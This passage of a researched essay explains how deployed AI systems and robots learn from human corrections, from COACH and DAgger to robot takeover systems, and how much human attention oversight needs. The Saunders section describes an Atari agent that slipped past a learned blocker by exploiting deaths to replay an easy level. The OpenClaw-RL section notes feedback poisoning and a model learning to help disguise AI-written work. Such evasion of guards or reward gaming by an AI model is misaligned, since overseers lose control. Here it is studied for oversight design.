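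In its basic form, COACH might train a policy that chooses between two actions at even odds, with one adjustable preference for each and a step size of 0.2. A first praise of 1 raises the probability of the praised action from 50% to 55%. Ten praises raise it to about 79%, and it stays there if the trainer gives no feedback the next ten times. But the gradient shrinks as an action becomes more certain. If the probability has reached 99%, a single criticism hardly changes it, and it would take more than 250 criticisms to make the other action the more likely of the two. This basic form therefore keeps a good habit when the trainer gives no feedback, but it is also slow to correct an established bad one.

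The word "convergent" in COACH's name refers to a proof that, if the feedback equals the advantage on average, the algorithm settles on a policy that no small change would improve. No trainer can meet this condition exactly, because the advantage depends on the policy's probabilities, which a person can only guess from watching. Shah and colleagues found that COACH can also choose the wrong action when trainers give immediate rewards instead. In their example, an agent can go right for a reward of 10 soon or left for about 14 in total later. If the task values early rewards much more than late ones, right is the better choice, but COACH goes left because it ignores the delay. They propose a corrected version and prove that it converges for immediate rewards, right-or-wrong verdicts and advantages.

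### Robots, Minecraft and the limits of the comparison

MacGlashan and colleagues compared the two methods on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. It chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it took 6 to 24 more actions in the 0.2 to 0.8 seconds a person usually needs to react. COACH assigned each score to the action six steps earlier and, with decreasing strength, to the actions before that. The trainer used a Nintendo Wii controller to give scores of +1, +4 and −1. At the decay rates the researchers chose, the weight of a +1 halved with about every half second back in time. The weight of a +4 took nearly four minutes to halve, so one press could reward a whole sequence of actions.

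COACH learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simplest: following a ball, approaching it when far away and retreating when near, and hiding from it. It failed at the other two, which the trainer taught in parts. In one, the robot had to travel back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. In the other, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave a +4 for the whole trip. With COACH, the robot then went to the cylinder without the ball to lead it.

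The researchers also set up a case in which praise made TAMER drop a correct behaviour. They taught the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid rewards that added up to a large score, and to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed. The trainer rewarded this once, and the robot drove off. TAMER had treated the single reward as a measurement of the value of staying, and lowered its estimate because the reward was smaller. With a step size of 0.2, for example, a score of 1 lowers an estimate of 5 to 4.2, so the robot would drive forward if the estimate for that action were 4.5. Under COACH, any positive score strengthens the action.

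This shows a weakness in TAMER, particularly for trainers who praise less as the learner improves. It is much weaker evidence about which method is better, because the only trainer was one of the researchers, the results are descriptions without success rates, and the +4 signal let the trainer reward long sequences under COACH in a way that was not possible under TAMER. The robot also used a variant of COACH that changes preferences more quickly than the formula above.

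Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, moved the comparison to the video game Minecraft and gave both methods neural networks. The agent's only input was the screen's pixels, and it could go forward, turn left or turn right. One task was to find a gold block in the middle of a room, and the other was to patrol the room's edge clockwise. Their version, Deep COACH, performed both tasks satisfactorily after fewer than 100 signals and 10 to 15 minutes of training. Deep TAMER also learned to find the block, but needed many more signals early on before its behaviour visibly changed. On patrol it stopped frequently, sometimes got stuck turning back and forth, and in some trials lost what it had learned and never recovered.

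The original COACH did worst at finding the block. It sometimes became so certain of one action that feedback could no longer change its behaviour, as the 99% example would suggest. Deep COACH counters this with an extra term in the update that keeps the probabilities close to even. Since the agent always takes the most probable action, a few signals are then enough to change what it does. This helps the trainer, who can see at once that a score has had an effect, but mistaken feedback can presumably change the agent's behaviour just as easily.

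Deep COACH also keeps changing the agent's weights while the trainer is silent. It stores each score with up to ten of the actions that led up to it, and trains on random samples from this store after every action. Late in training the agent sometimes cut across the middle of the room, and Arumugam and colleagues attribute these lapses to a few updates from stored feedback. The agent almost always corrected itself after a few more updates. These changes would have puzzled a trainer who relied on the rule that no feedback means no change.

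Two of the paper's authors did all the training, with the game slowed down to give them time to react, and ran only three to five trials per method. They tuned the settings informally and used the same learning rate for Deep TAMER as for Deep COACH, which may not have suited Deep TAMER. They left tests with inexperienced trainers to later work.

### Thumbs, comments and the part at fault

A robot's action is a single thing to praise or blame, but a chatbot's reply may depend on several hidden steps, and a thumbs-down doesn't show which of them went wrong. *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022) compared different kinds of feedback on two dialogue models from Meta, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR. Both models wrote a search query, searched the internet and composed a reply from the results.

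Paid crowdworkers proposed 1,108 tasks, such as finding child-friendly resorts in the Bahamas. Others tried to complete these tasks by talking to the models. They marked each reply as satisfactory or not, and explained in their own words what was wrong with the bad ones. They also chose whether the fault lay in the search query, the use of the results or elsewhere, and supplied a better query, the relevant passage or a better reply. The conversation continued from this correction, so that one failure did not spoil the rest. The data set contains over 210,000 messages.

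The researchers trained versions of each model on different parts of this feedback and had crowdworkers rate each version's replies in new conversations. The table gives the percentage they rated good.

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Free-text comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Good-or-bad verdicts (best method tested) | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Better replies written by the workers | 40.3% | 52.2% |
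| Corrections to the component at fault | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Component corrections and verdicts together | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Of the single types of feedback, corrections to the faulty component improved both models most. SeeKeR improved more evenly because it has a separate step for picking out relevant knowledge, which the corrections could train directly. Its share of replies with a bad search query fell from 11.9% to 8.6%, and its share with badly used results fell from 12.5% to 10.5%. BlenderBot 2 has no such step. Its queries improved, but its share of replies with badly used results rose from 18.6% to 20.8%.

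The workers who named the faulty component also supplied the right query or passage, so it's unclear from the experiment how much naming the fault helped by itself. A bank that only added a menu of possible faults to its thumbs-down button might gain much less.

More surprisingly, written comments did slightly worse than bare verdicts. The training method probably explains this. The researchers taught the model to predict the worker's comment, with markers to show that this was not an ordinary reply. This teaches the model what a complaint about its reply would look like, but only indirectly how to avoid one. They used the verdicts to train a second output that judged each possible next word as the model wrote and steered it away from words typical of bad replies. Cruder ways of using the same verdicts gave smaller gains. Xu and colleagues say that other methods might get more out of comments.

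Feedback collected on some models also proved useful for training a larger one. BlenderBot 3, which has 175 billion weights, was trained on component corrections collected from models about a sixtieth of its size, together with other dialogue data. Of its replies, 64.8% were good, compared with 43.0% for a general language model of the same size given only a few examples. This is encouraging for companies that employ trainers, because the trainers' work can still be useful when a better model arrives.

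These were weak models by the standards of 2026, and the percentages are a poor guide to how current ones would perform. The crowdworkers were also paid to give feedback on every reply. Xu and colleagues warn that real users might use a system less if it kept asking for detailed explanations, and think brief or conversational feedback may suit them better.

### Reading both signals in the next message

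People often correct a chatbot during a conversation, even if they would never fill in a feedback form. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains on these corrections while people use it. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on a person's own computer and sends its requests to a language model elsewhere. OpenClaw-RL hosts that model, collects the conversations and updates the weights after every 16 samples.

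When the user replies, another language model, the judge, reads the assistant's last answer and the user's new message. It votes +1, −1 or 0 on the answer, and the system can take the majority of several votes as the score. A user who repeats the question, for example, probably did not get what they wanted. The judge also decides whether the message contains a usable correction and, if it does, condenses it into a short hint. The judge can get both a low score and a hint from "You should have checked the file first", but only a score from "thanks, looks good".

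The system trains on the hint much as Dong and colleagues trained their models on notes from games. It adds the hint to the original request, and a model calculates how probable each word of the old answer, and each likely alternative, would be given both. Training then shifts the assistant's own probabilities towards these.

In the double-charge case, suppose the model gave "cancel" a probability of 80% and "dispute" 10% at the decisive point, and a hint about the bank's rule changes these to 20% and 60%. The system takes the difference in the logarithms, which is about −1.4 for "cancel" and 1.8 for "dispute". In the tests with simulated users, it capped these at −1 and 1. It then multiplies each difference by the word's original probability, so the push away from "cancel" is eight times as strong as the push towards "dispute". These precautions keep training stable, but they also mean that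 a single hint does little to teach a model something it would hardly ever have said.

For each correction, the system generates three possible hints and keeps the one that agrees best with the words the model was already likely to use. In a test with a larger model, the full method needed about 12.5 sessions to learn the users' preferences. Picking hints at random raised that to 16.1, slightly more than the 15.8 needed with scores alone.

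Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, simulated all the users in these tests. It played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, who worked through school mathematics problems with the help of a much smaller model. The student wanted homework that did not look AI-written, without bold type or numbered lists. The teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!". The first message in each session never mentioned these preferences. Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions it took until the smaller model's first answer satisfied the user in three sessions in a row, and averaged the counts over five runs.

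When the three users shared one model, the full method took 10.3 sessions on average, compared with 14.1 for scores alone and 29.7 for hints alone. A hint carries much more information than a score, but the judge found hints in only some of the messages, so the hints-only method had to wait for them. Xu and colleagues had also got their best results by combining detailed corrections with plain verdicts.

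Wang and colleagues also compared their system, OpenClaw-RL, with Mem0 and Cognee, two commercial-style memory products that store what they learn about the user and leave the model's weights unchanged. With a shared model, the memory products took 14.5 and 14.9 sessions. When each user had a separate model, OpenClaw-RL's lead disappeared. It took 15.0 sessions, and both memory products took 15.1. For the student, Mem0 was clearly faster, at 13.4 sessions compared with 19.2 for OpenClaw-RL. The researchers suspect that the three users' goals reinforced one another in the shared model. That is plausible, since the preferences concerned different jobs and did not conflict. Real customers sharing a model might want opposite things, and the experiment didn't test that.

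The preferences were also easy to check, because a program could look for bold type, measure length or search for a friendly phrase. The tests show that the system can pick up a style within a dozen or so conversations, but not that it can learn when a bank should cancel a card, or that the judge would read a real customer's sarcasm correctly. If a customer closes the window without replying, whether pleased or angry, the judge has no next message to assess.

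The method also has no check on whether a preference is a good one to learn. The student wanted help hiding the use of AI, and the system learned to provide it. The researchers say that misleading or malicious feedback could poison the model and that the training data would need stronger filtering. Since the hints are short texts, a moderator could read them before the update more easily than whole conversations, though the researchers did not try this.

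### Lessons stored outside the weights

In the bank simulation by Tablan and colleagues, how the agent wrote its lessons explains much of the difference in effect between a verdict and a correction.

After each conversation, the agent received its feedback and had one turn to write. It had to write at least one WHEN/THEN rule linking a situation to an action. For the double charge, a rule might be "WHEN a customer reports that a known shop has charged her twice, THEN open a dispute and leave the card active." The agent also gave each rule a title and, as the main search key, a question that a later agent might ask when it needed the rule. It had to leave out names and account numbers.

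The feedback the agent received determined what it could write. After a success, it saved the action that had worked as a "verified rule". If it was told only that it had failed, it could record the action as something to avoid, but was instructed not to guess the right one. If it failed and was given a correction, it also received a list of the differences between the correct actions and its own. It then wrote a verified rule, which a program blocked from being saved if it omitted a crucial detail such as the name of an account type.

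A warning rules out one wrong action, but a banking task may have many others, so the agent that received only verdicts had to find the right action by trial and error. Without memory, Mistral Large failed 84 of the 97 tasks on all four attempts. It solved 5 of those 84 at least once with verdicts, and 22 with corrections. Its overall success rate was 6.4% without memory, 10.3% with verdicts and 17.0% with corrections.

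Claude Sonnet 5 started from a much higher level than Mistral Large and gained more in absolute terms. With corrections, it solved 26 tasks on the first attempt and 48 on the fourth, and it solved 28 of the 57 tasks it had never solved without memory. To save money, the researchers did not test it with verdicts alone, so the comparison between verdicts and corrections comes only from Mistral Large, with a single run of each condition.

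Verdicts did better than corrections on one measure, how often the agent repeated a success. After Mistral Large solved a task, it solved it again on the next attempt 88% of the time with verdicts, 65% with corrections and 61% without any memory. This may be because the verdict-only agent kept solving tasks it could work out for itself, while corrections helped it through harder tasks that it solved less reliably. Whatever the reason, a trainer who sees the agent succeed once on a corrected task should test it several more times before counting the task as learned.

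The agent also had to find a rule and judge whether it applied. It searched the memory only when it chose to, though the customer's first message included a reminder to search before answering. The agent can also wrongly apply a rule to a case that only looks similar. Sonnet solved one task in three of four attempts without memory, but failed it every time when given the lessons from its own corrections. The researchers tried to limit such errors by having the agent merge two rules for similar situations into one with branches, such as IF the shop is familiar THEN open a dispute, and IF it is not THEN cancel the card. Across all the tasks, though, the losses were no larger than chance would explain.

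A trainer can read a stored rule to see what the agent learned from a correction, but the agent could not easily revise one. The agent was instructed never to contradict or weaken a verified rule. If its experience conflicted with one, it could only save a separate note saying so. This makes sense in an experiment where the corrections are always right. In a real bank, a trainer may misremember the policy or the policy may change, and a wrong rule would then stay in force until somebody noticed and removed it.

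The lessons also helped a model that had not written them. Tablan and colleagues froze each store and let the other model read it. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts with Sonnet's lessons, compared with 17.0% with its own. Sonnet improved from 24.8% to 31.4% by reading the lessons of Mistral, a much weaker model. The tasks were the same 97, so the experiment did not test new kinds of request. But it suggests that trainers' written corrections can stay useful when a developer replaces the model behind an agent.

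## Correcting a deployed robot by taking over its controls

A person watching a robot at work can prevent an error by taking over the controls, making the right movements and handing control back. The robot can later train on a recording of the correction, so the person doesn't have to score the mistake or describe it.

### Why copying an expert breaks down over long tasks

The simplest way to teach a robot is imitation learning. An expert does the task many times, usually by remote control, and the robot's policy learns to predict what the expert did in each situation. But the recordings of the expert contain only the situations the expert got into. If the robot grips a gear slightly too far to the left, it may have no example of what to do next. Its next movement is likely to be worse and to take it further from anything in the recordings.

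Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on how bad this can get. They divide a task into T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. The copy's error rate, ε, is how often it would choose a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert reaches. The limit is:

total cost of the copy ≤ total cost of the expert + T² × ε

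With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.01, a policy trained to copy an expert can make up to 100² × 0.01 = 100 more mistakes than the expert, which means failing at every step. This is possible because the error rate is measured only on the expert's path. Suppose the copy always gets the first step wrong but would get the other 99 right if it were where the expert was. Its error rate is 0.01, but if it can't recover from the first mistake, it gets all 100 steps wrong.

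Errors spread evenly over the task can do at most about half that damage. Ross and colleagues also cite a milder case, in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. It trains on correct previous items, but in use it has only its own predictions. For the same 100 steps and error rate of 0.01, their formula gives about 29 mistakes, compared with one if no mistake led to others.

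Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects the missing examples. The expert demonstrates the task and a first policy trains on the recordings. That policy then runs the system, mistakes included, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action. The program adds these labels to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on everything, and repeats. The limit becomes:

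total cost of the learner ≤ total cost of the expert + u × T × ε(N) + a constant

Here ε(N) is the lowest error rate that a single policy could achieve across the situations visited in N rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. When the expert can recover almost at once, u is about 1, so the extra cost over 100 steps with an error rate of 0.01 is about 1 plus the constant.

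The two results are not quite comparable, because an error rate of 0.01 may be harder to reach when the policy must also handle the situations its own mistakes lead to. The proof assumes unlimited recordings in each round and roughly u × T rounds, or about 100 in this example. It also assumes a training objective with a convenient mathematical shape, which neural networks generally lack. It shows only that one of the policies produced along the way will be good, not necessarily the last, so somebody still has to test them.

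The expert's ability to recover from the robot's mistakes matters most. If a robot drops a glass, no expert can put it back together, so u can be as large as the number of remaining steps, and DAgger's limit may be no better than plain copying's. Likewise, if a bank agent cancels a card, a trainer may not be able to reverse that in the next message.

Ross and colleagues used a human expert to teach one program to steer a car in the game Super Tux Kart, and a planning program to teach another to play Super Mario Bros. DAgger did better than earlier methods in both. But with a real robot, it is awkward for a person to keep naming the right action while the program moves the arm. Later researchers therefore used human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), in which the person watches and takes over when necessary. This is more natural, but it produces labels only where the person steps in, so DAgger's guarantee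 no longer strictly applies.

### Sirius, a robot that retrains on its operator's takeovers

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, describe Sirius, a system in which an operator watches a robot work and can take over its controls. The robot starts with a policy trained on a small number of demonstrations. When it makes a mistake or seems about to, the operator moves its arm with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller for movement in three dimensions. With this help, the robot completed the task every time.

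Sirius then sorts the recorded actions by who was acting and when. The operator took about two seconds to react, and the robot performed about 15 actions in that time, so Sirius treats the 15 actions before each takeover as probable mistakes. Takeovers get half of the total influence on training, probable mistakes get none, demonstrations keep the same share they have in the data, and the robot's other actions get the rest. An action's weight is its class's intended share of the influence divided by that class's share of the data. The table shows this calculation for an invented dataset.

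| Recorded actions | Share of the data | Share of influence in training | Weight of each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Takeovers | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| The 15 actions before each takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| The robot's other actions | 75% | 40% | 0.53 |

The policy is trained to imitate these actions, with more emphasis on those given higher weights. Meanwhile the robot keeps working with the previous policy, which the new one replaces when training finishes. Liu and colleagues ran three such rounds, each lasting until the operator's takeovers had produced a third as much data as the original demonstrations.

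Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two tasks in simulation, fitting a nut over a column and hanging a tool on a hook, and two with a real arm, inserting gears and packing a coffee pod into a drawer. They compared it with three other methods. One, Intervention Weighted Regression, also gives takeovers extra weight but doesn't separate out the actions just before them. The other two, plain imitation and a form of reinforcement learning, trained on the data Sirius had collected. After three rounds, Sirius had the highest success rate without human help on all four tasks. Liu and colleagues reported that it beat the best existing methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on the real robot.

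The real-robot figure is less certain. It comes from one training run per method and 32 trials of whichever checkpoint did best in a short preliminary test. With so few trials, a policy that really succeeds 80% of the time would often score 7 points too high or too low. The simulated tests, which used three training runs and 100 trials per checkpoint, also support the weighting. Success was highest when takeovers had half the influence, and lower when they had either more or less.

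Takeovers were also the most useful data to keep. When the researchers limited the memory to 500 attempts, out of more than 3,000 for the nut task, they got the best results by discarding the attempts with the fewest takeovers. The resulting policy did at least as well as one trained on everything and learned twice as fast.

The operator's share of the recorded actions fell from round to round, and it fell further with Sirius than with Intervention Weighted Regression. In ten consecutive runs of the gear task, the operator stepped in often and for long periods at the start, but only rarely and briefly by the third round. This doesn't measure how much attention the job took, since somebody still had to watch the robot constantly. Each task had only one operator, so the results may partly reflect that person's skill and tolerance for risk.

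### Adding the robot's own practice

A policy that imitates a person's corrections is unlikely to outperform that person. DAgger's guarantee has the same limit, since it compares the learner's performance with the expert's. Newer systems therefore combine takeovers with reinforcement learning, so the robot can also learn by trial and error.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, HIL-SERL, developed at the University of California, Berkeley. For each task, the researchers first train a program to recognise success from camera images and record 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then practises, receiving a reward only when the program classifies the task as complete. An operator takes over when the robot gets stuck or is about to go wrong. The system stores the operator's actions both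 with the demonstrations and with the robot's own experience, and draws half of each training batch from each store. Human examples therefore remain a large share of the training data however long the robot practises, but the rewards determine which actions it learns to choose.

The robots learned to insert a memory card into a computer, fit a car dashboard, assemble an IKEA shelf and knock a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, among other tasks. Most tasks took between one and two and a half hours of training, and fitting a timing belt took six. Every final policy succeeded in all its trials, with 10 trials for the complete shelf and 100 for each other task. Imitation learning had an average success rate of 49.7%, ranging from 2% for the timing belt to 95% for clipping a cable. For most tasks, the imitation learning method was HG-DAgger, trained with the same number of attempts as HIL-SERL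 and a similar number of corrections. HIL-SERL's policies were also faster, taking 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for imitation learning.

Luo and colleagues also tested the robot without live corrections, giving it 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 or 30. Success fell to 48% for the memory card and to zero for the dashboard, but stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan. The Jenga robot had no live corrections, because a person can't usefully correct a whip in mid-swing. Corrections seem most valuable when a task is too long or delicate for the robot to succeed by chance, and when there is time to step in.

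The policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise left the robot to explore. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly taking over for a long stretch and finishing the job, because the system then overestimates how well the robot was doing. Presumably it counts the operator's success as a sign that the situation before the takeover was good, even though the robot couldn't have succeeded alone. This can happen even if all the operator's movements are good.

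As training went on, the operator's share of control fell to zero in the tasks the researchers plotted, but with HG-DAgger it didn't fall consistently. A robot that succeeds in all 100 trials could still have a failure rate of up to about 3%. The experiments took place in a laboratory, with a separate policy for each task, so they show that robots can learn quickly under supervision but don't yet show that they can learn on the job.

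*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar combination to a much larger model from Physical Intelligence, a company that makes general-purpose models for robots. The model takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. It first trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot, then on demonstrations of a particular task. The robot then attempts the task, sometimes alone and sometimes with an operator who can take over, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure.

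A second model learns from these marks to estimate how many steps remain before the robot finishes. Suppose it estimates 200 steps, and 50 steps later it estimates 120. The robot has made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50, so what it did had an advantage of 30. If the advantage is above a threshold for the task, the program labels the action positive, and otherwise negative. The policy trains on all the actions with their labels, and when the robot is working, the program sets the policy to produce positive ones. Sirius ignores probable mistakes, whereas this method, called RECAP, uses them as examples of poor actions. But RECAP labels every human correction positive, on the assumption that experts always correct well.

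On the two hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, training on the robot's attempts more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates were above 90% for every task except varied laundry. Box assembly took two rounds, each using 600 attempts without an operator and 360 with one. Output per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second.

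These results don't show how much of the gain came from corrections, because the main experiments never compare the same task with and without them. Two of the improvements happened without any corrections. When the robot folded T-shirts and shorts, practice alone raised output by 50%. In another test, the robot often left a shirt's collar facing down, but after two rounds of 600 attempts it succeeded 97% of the time. People still guided the robot in both cases by defining and judging success, without taking over its controls.

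Amin and colleagues think takeovers are good for fixing large mistakes and showing the robot solutions it would not find on its own, but, "in contrast to theory", can't do everything. Taking over disrupts the task, even experts correct inconsistently, and a person can hardly demonstrate a slight improvement in speed. HIL-SERL's lead over HG-DAgger fits this view.

The company also found that it could help prevent drift by starting each round from the same pre-trained checkpoint and training it on all the data collected so far, instead of continuing from the latest version. This is a simple precaution for any system with human trainers, although it means repeating the earlier training in every round.

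Researchers were still refining the approach in late 2026. *ReF-HIL* (2026) tests a new way of using corrections and compares it with HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL on five real tasks. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises existing methods for applying reinforcement learning to a whole task that could be divided into stages.

### What companies report from warehouses and homes

All three main robot studies have been peer reviewed. Sirius appeared at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in 2023, and Tech Briefs reports that the HIL-SERL study appears in the journal *Science Robotics*. The π∗0.6 paper began as a company preprint, and *Robotics: Science and Systems XXII* published it in July 2026. Reviewers can judge a method and its analysis, but they rarely rerun the robot experiments, and everyone who wrote the π∗0.6 paper was describing their own company's product. The paper's long demonstrations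 are weaker evidence than its measured comparisons. It mentions 13 hours of making espresso, which Physical Intelligence's announcement calls "an entire day".

Less evidence comes from robots at customers' sites. In a web post by Physical Intelligence (2026), two partners report their own results. Weave, whose robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, says that adding its data to the model's pre-training halved the number of times its remote specialists had to step in per load. Ultra, whose robots pack online orders, reports a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of time and the shift lasted eight hours, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes. Ultra says that its operators' takeovers also produce data for the next model.

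This is the Sirius arrangement on a commercial scale, and it is encouraging that businesses find it worth running. But the figures don't isolate the effect of corrections. Weave's data presumably included ordinary folding as well as takeovers, so the improvement might have come from having more examples of any kind. Ultra's figure covers a single shift that the company chose. Both robots also ran π0.6, the version without RECAP's training from practice.

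The American company 1X includes remote guidance with NEO, its humanoid home robot, which costs $20,000 or $499 a month. Orders opened in October 2025. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, NEO can do only basic chores by itself at first. For anything else, the owner books a session in which an employee in a virtual-reality headset controls the robot. The company says every session improves the model and owners can refuse to share their data. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that the chief executive, Bernt Børnich, described the first deliveries as an experiment in which customers help the robots learn.

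Neither account includes measurements of what the robots have learned. An early trial by journalists, in which a person controlled NEO throughout, showed only how hard the work is even for a human operator. The robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing.

The booked sessions also differ from the takeovers in Sirius. An operator who guides NEO through a whole chore is giving a demonstration, so the recording covers the situations an expert reaches rather than those the robot would reach by itself. Homes offer far more variety than a laboratory, which should help. But if 1X trained only on such sessions, it would face the problem that DAgger was meant to solve. 1X would learn more by letting NEO attempt a chore while the operator watched and stepped in when necessary, though few owners may want a robot practising on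 their belongings.

### Why chatbots are a harder case

Robots give such clear results partly because people can see whether they have succeeded. A memory card is either in its slot or not, and the judgements of Luo and colleagues' recognition program usually matched people's more than 95% of the time. By contrast, a bank customer who leaves a chat satisfied may have received wrong advice that nobody discovers for months. Some robot tasks do need judgement. Physical Intelligence's raters assessed several aspects of quality before counting an attempt as a success, and somebody had to decide that a shirt's collar should face up. Once people had settled such questions, they could apply the same test to every attempt.

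A takeover also provides the right action in a form the policy can train on directly, because the operator's hand movements become commands to the arm. Scores and comments need interpreting first. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is a trainer rewriting its reply. Crowdworkers' rewrites improved Meta's dialogue models, but by much less than takeovers improved the robots. A rewritten reply is only one of many good replies, and it doesn't show the trainer how the customer would have responded.

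Training also carried little risk of losing skills the robots needed. Researchers tested each policy on the task it had practised, so they did not need to check whether learning to grip a gear better had made it worse at folding shirts. An update to a chatbot, by contrast, can affect thousands of kinds of request that the trainer never considered.

Finally, the robots had only a few teachers, who shared a goal and had good reason to teach well. Sirius can treat the robot's actions in the two seconds before a takeover as mistakes because one attentive person decided when to step in. If dozens of operators stepped in at different points, out of caution or impatience, Sirius would discard many good actions and keep some bad ones.

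## How much human attention supervision requires

Suppose a company's chatbot holds a million conversations a day and a reviewer can read 200 of them in a working day, or one every 2.4 minutes. Reading everything would take 5,000 people. Reading a random 1% would take 50, which a large company could afford. Most conversations would then go unread, whereas the operators who took over robots' controls could watch one machine all the time.

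If a fault occurs 100 times a day, a 1% sample has about a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of missing every instance that day. The sample contains one instance a day on average, so reviewers will probably find the fault within a few days. A fault that occurs ten times a day appears in the sample only about once in ten days. In both cases, the chatbot makes the mistake about 100 times for each time a reviewer sees it. To have a 95% chance of finding a fault on any given day, the company would need about 150 reviewers for the more common fault and about 1,300 for the rarer one. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every fault they read, which is optimistic because their attention lapses.

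Reviewing a sample of conversations is much better for correcting a system's general behavior than for stopping individual bad outputs, because reviewers find faults after a delay. If a chatbot is too curt, 100 curt replies do little harm, and 10,000 conversations a day give trainers more than enough material to correct it. But if it wrongly cancels a customer's bank card, the customer finds out before the reviewer does.

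### Training a classifier to take over the blocking

A person can block a system's bad actions for a while, and a program can then learn to copy those decisions and apply them to everything the system does. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried this with reinforcement-learning agents that were learning to play three Atari games. Nothing in these games is a real catastrophe, so the researchers chose an event in each to treat as one. In Pong, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen; in Space Invaders, shooting the barriers that protect the player; and in Road Runner, losing a life on the first level.

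Two of the researchers acted as overseers. The game ran slowly enough for the overseer to check every frame and replace any catastrophic action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty for each action replaced. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a classifier, the Blocker, on which actions the overseer had blocked. They set it to block in doubtful cases, because a missed catastrophe was worse than a false alarm. The Blocker then took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, with the game at normal speed.

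Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents overseen by a person and then by the Blocker caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

Road Runner was harder partly because dying at the right moment let the agent replay the first level, where points were easier to get. An early version of the Blocker seemed to work until about 16 million frames into training, when the agent found that it could move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker did not classify this as dangerous. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 frames of training data, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20. The repair was quick, but somebody had to notice the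 problem long after the human's work was supposed to be finished.

The experiment also shows why a guard may have to stay in place for as long as a system keeps learning. The researchers trained other agents that received large penalties for catastrophes but that nobody blocked after the first phase, and these agents never stopped causing catastrophes. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 30%. The researchers blame catastrophic forgetting, because the rate of attempts dropped only when they turned learning off. Once an agent stops making a mistake, it no longer gets examples of why it was a mistake, so it can forget what it learned from them.

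Saunders and colleagues give a formula for the human time needed:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person takes to check one observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe the agent attempts, and N is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs as examples. For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about 4.4 hours. But ρ rises as the agent gets safer. Once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, ρ was about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, the labelling would have taken 110 days without a break. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can fall off ledges in many different rooms, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach them all, and overseeing it would take a person at least a year. The researchers conclude that their version of the method would not scale to such games.

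For the common fault in the invented chatbot, ρ is 10,000. Even if 120 examples were enough, as they were for the very simple catastrophe in Pong, the 50 reviewers would need 120 days to find them. The company could save time by deliberately provoking the fault, much as Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early. It would also have to choose faults that a guard can stop at the last moment, such as the catastrophes in all three games or a bank agent being about to cancel a card. Misleading advice that builds up over twenty messages is harder to block, because each message may look harmless on its own.

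Robotics researchers are trying to automate more of the overseer's job. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an agent that learns when to interrupt a robot in training, what to do instead and when to return control. A person can still take over if needed.

### Letting the learner decide when to ask

A system could save more human attention by calling a person only when it needs one. The theoretical problem is whether a learner can do this and still avoid irreversible mistakes. An untried action may be excellent or disastrous, and a learner without help can find out only by trying it.

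*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised, pessimistic agent. It assigns a probability to each possible world on a list and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. It selects the most probable worlds, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected result across the selected worlds, then picks the plan for which that result is highest.

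Such an agent would hardly ever try anything new, so it has a mentor. At each step, the agent draws one possible world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. The mentor chooses the next action if the mentor's result exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst case of zero.

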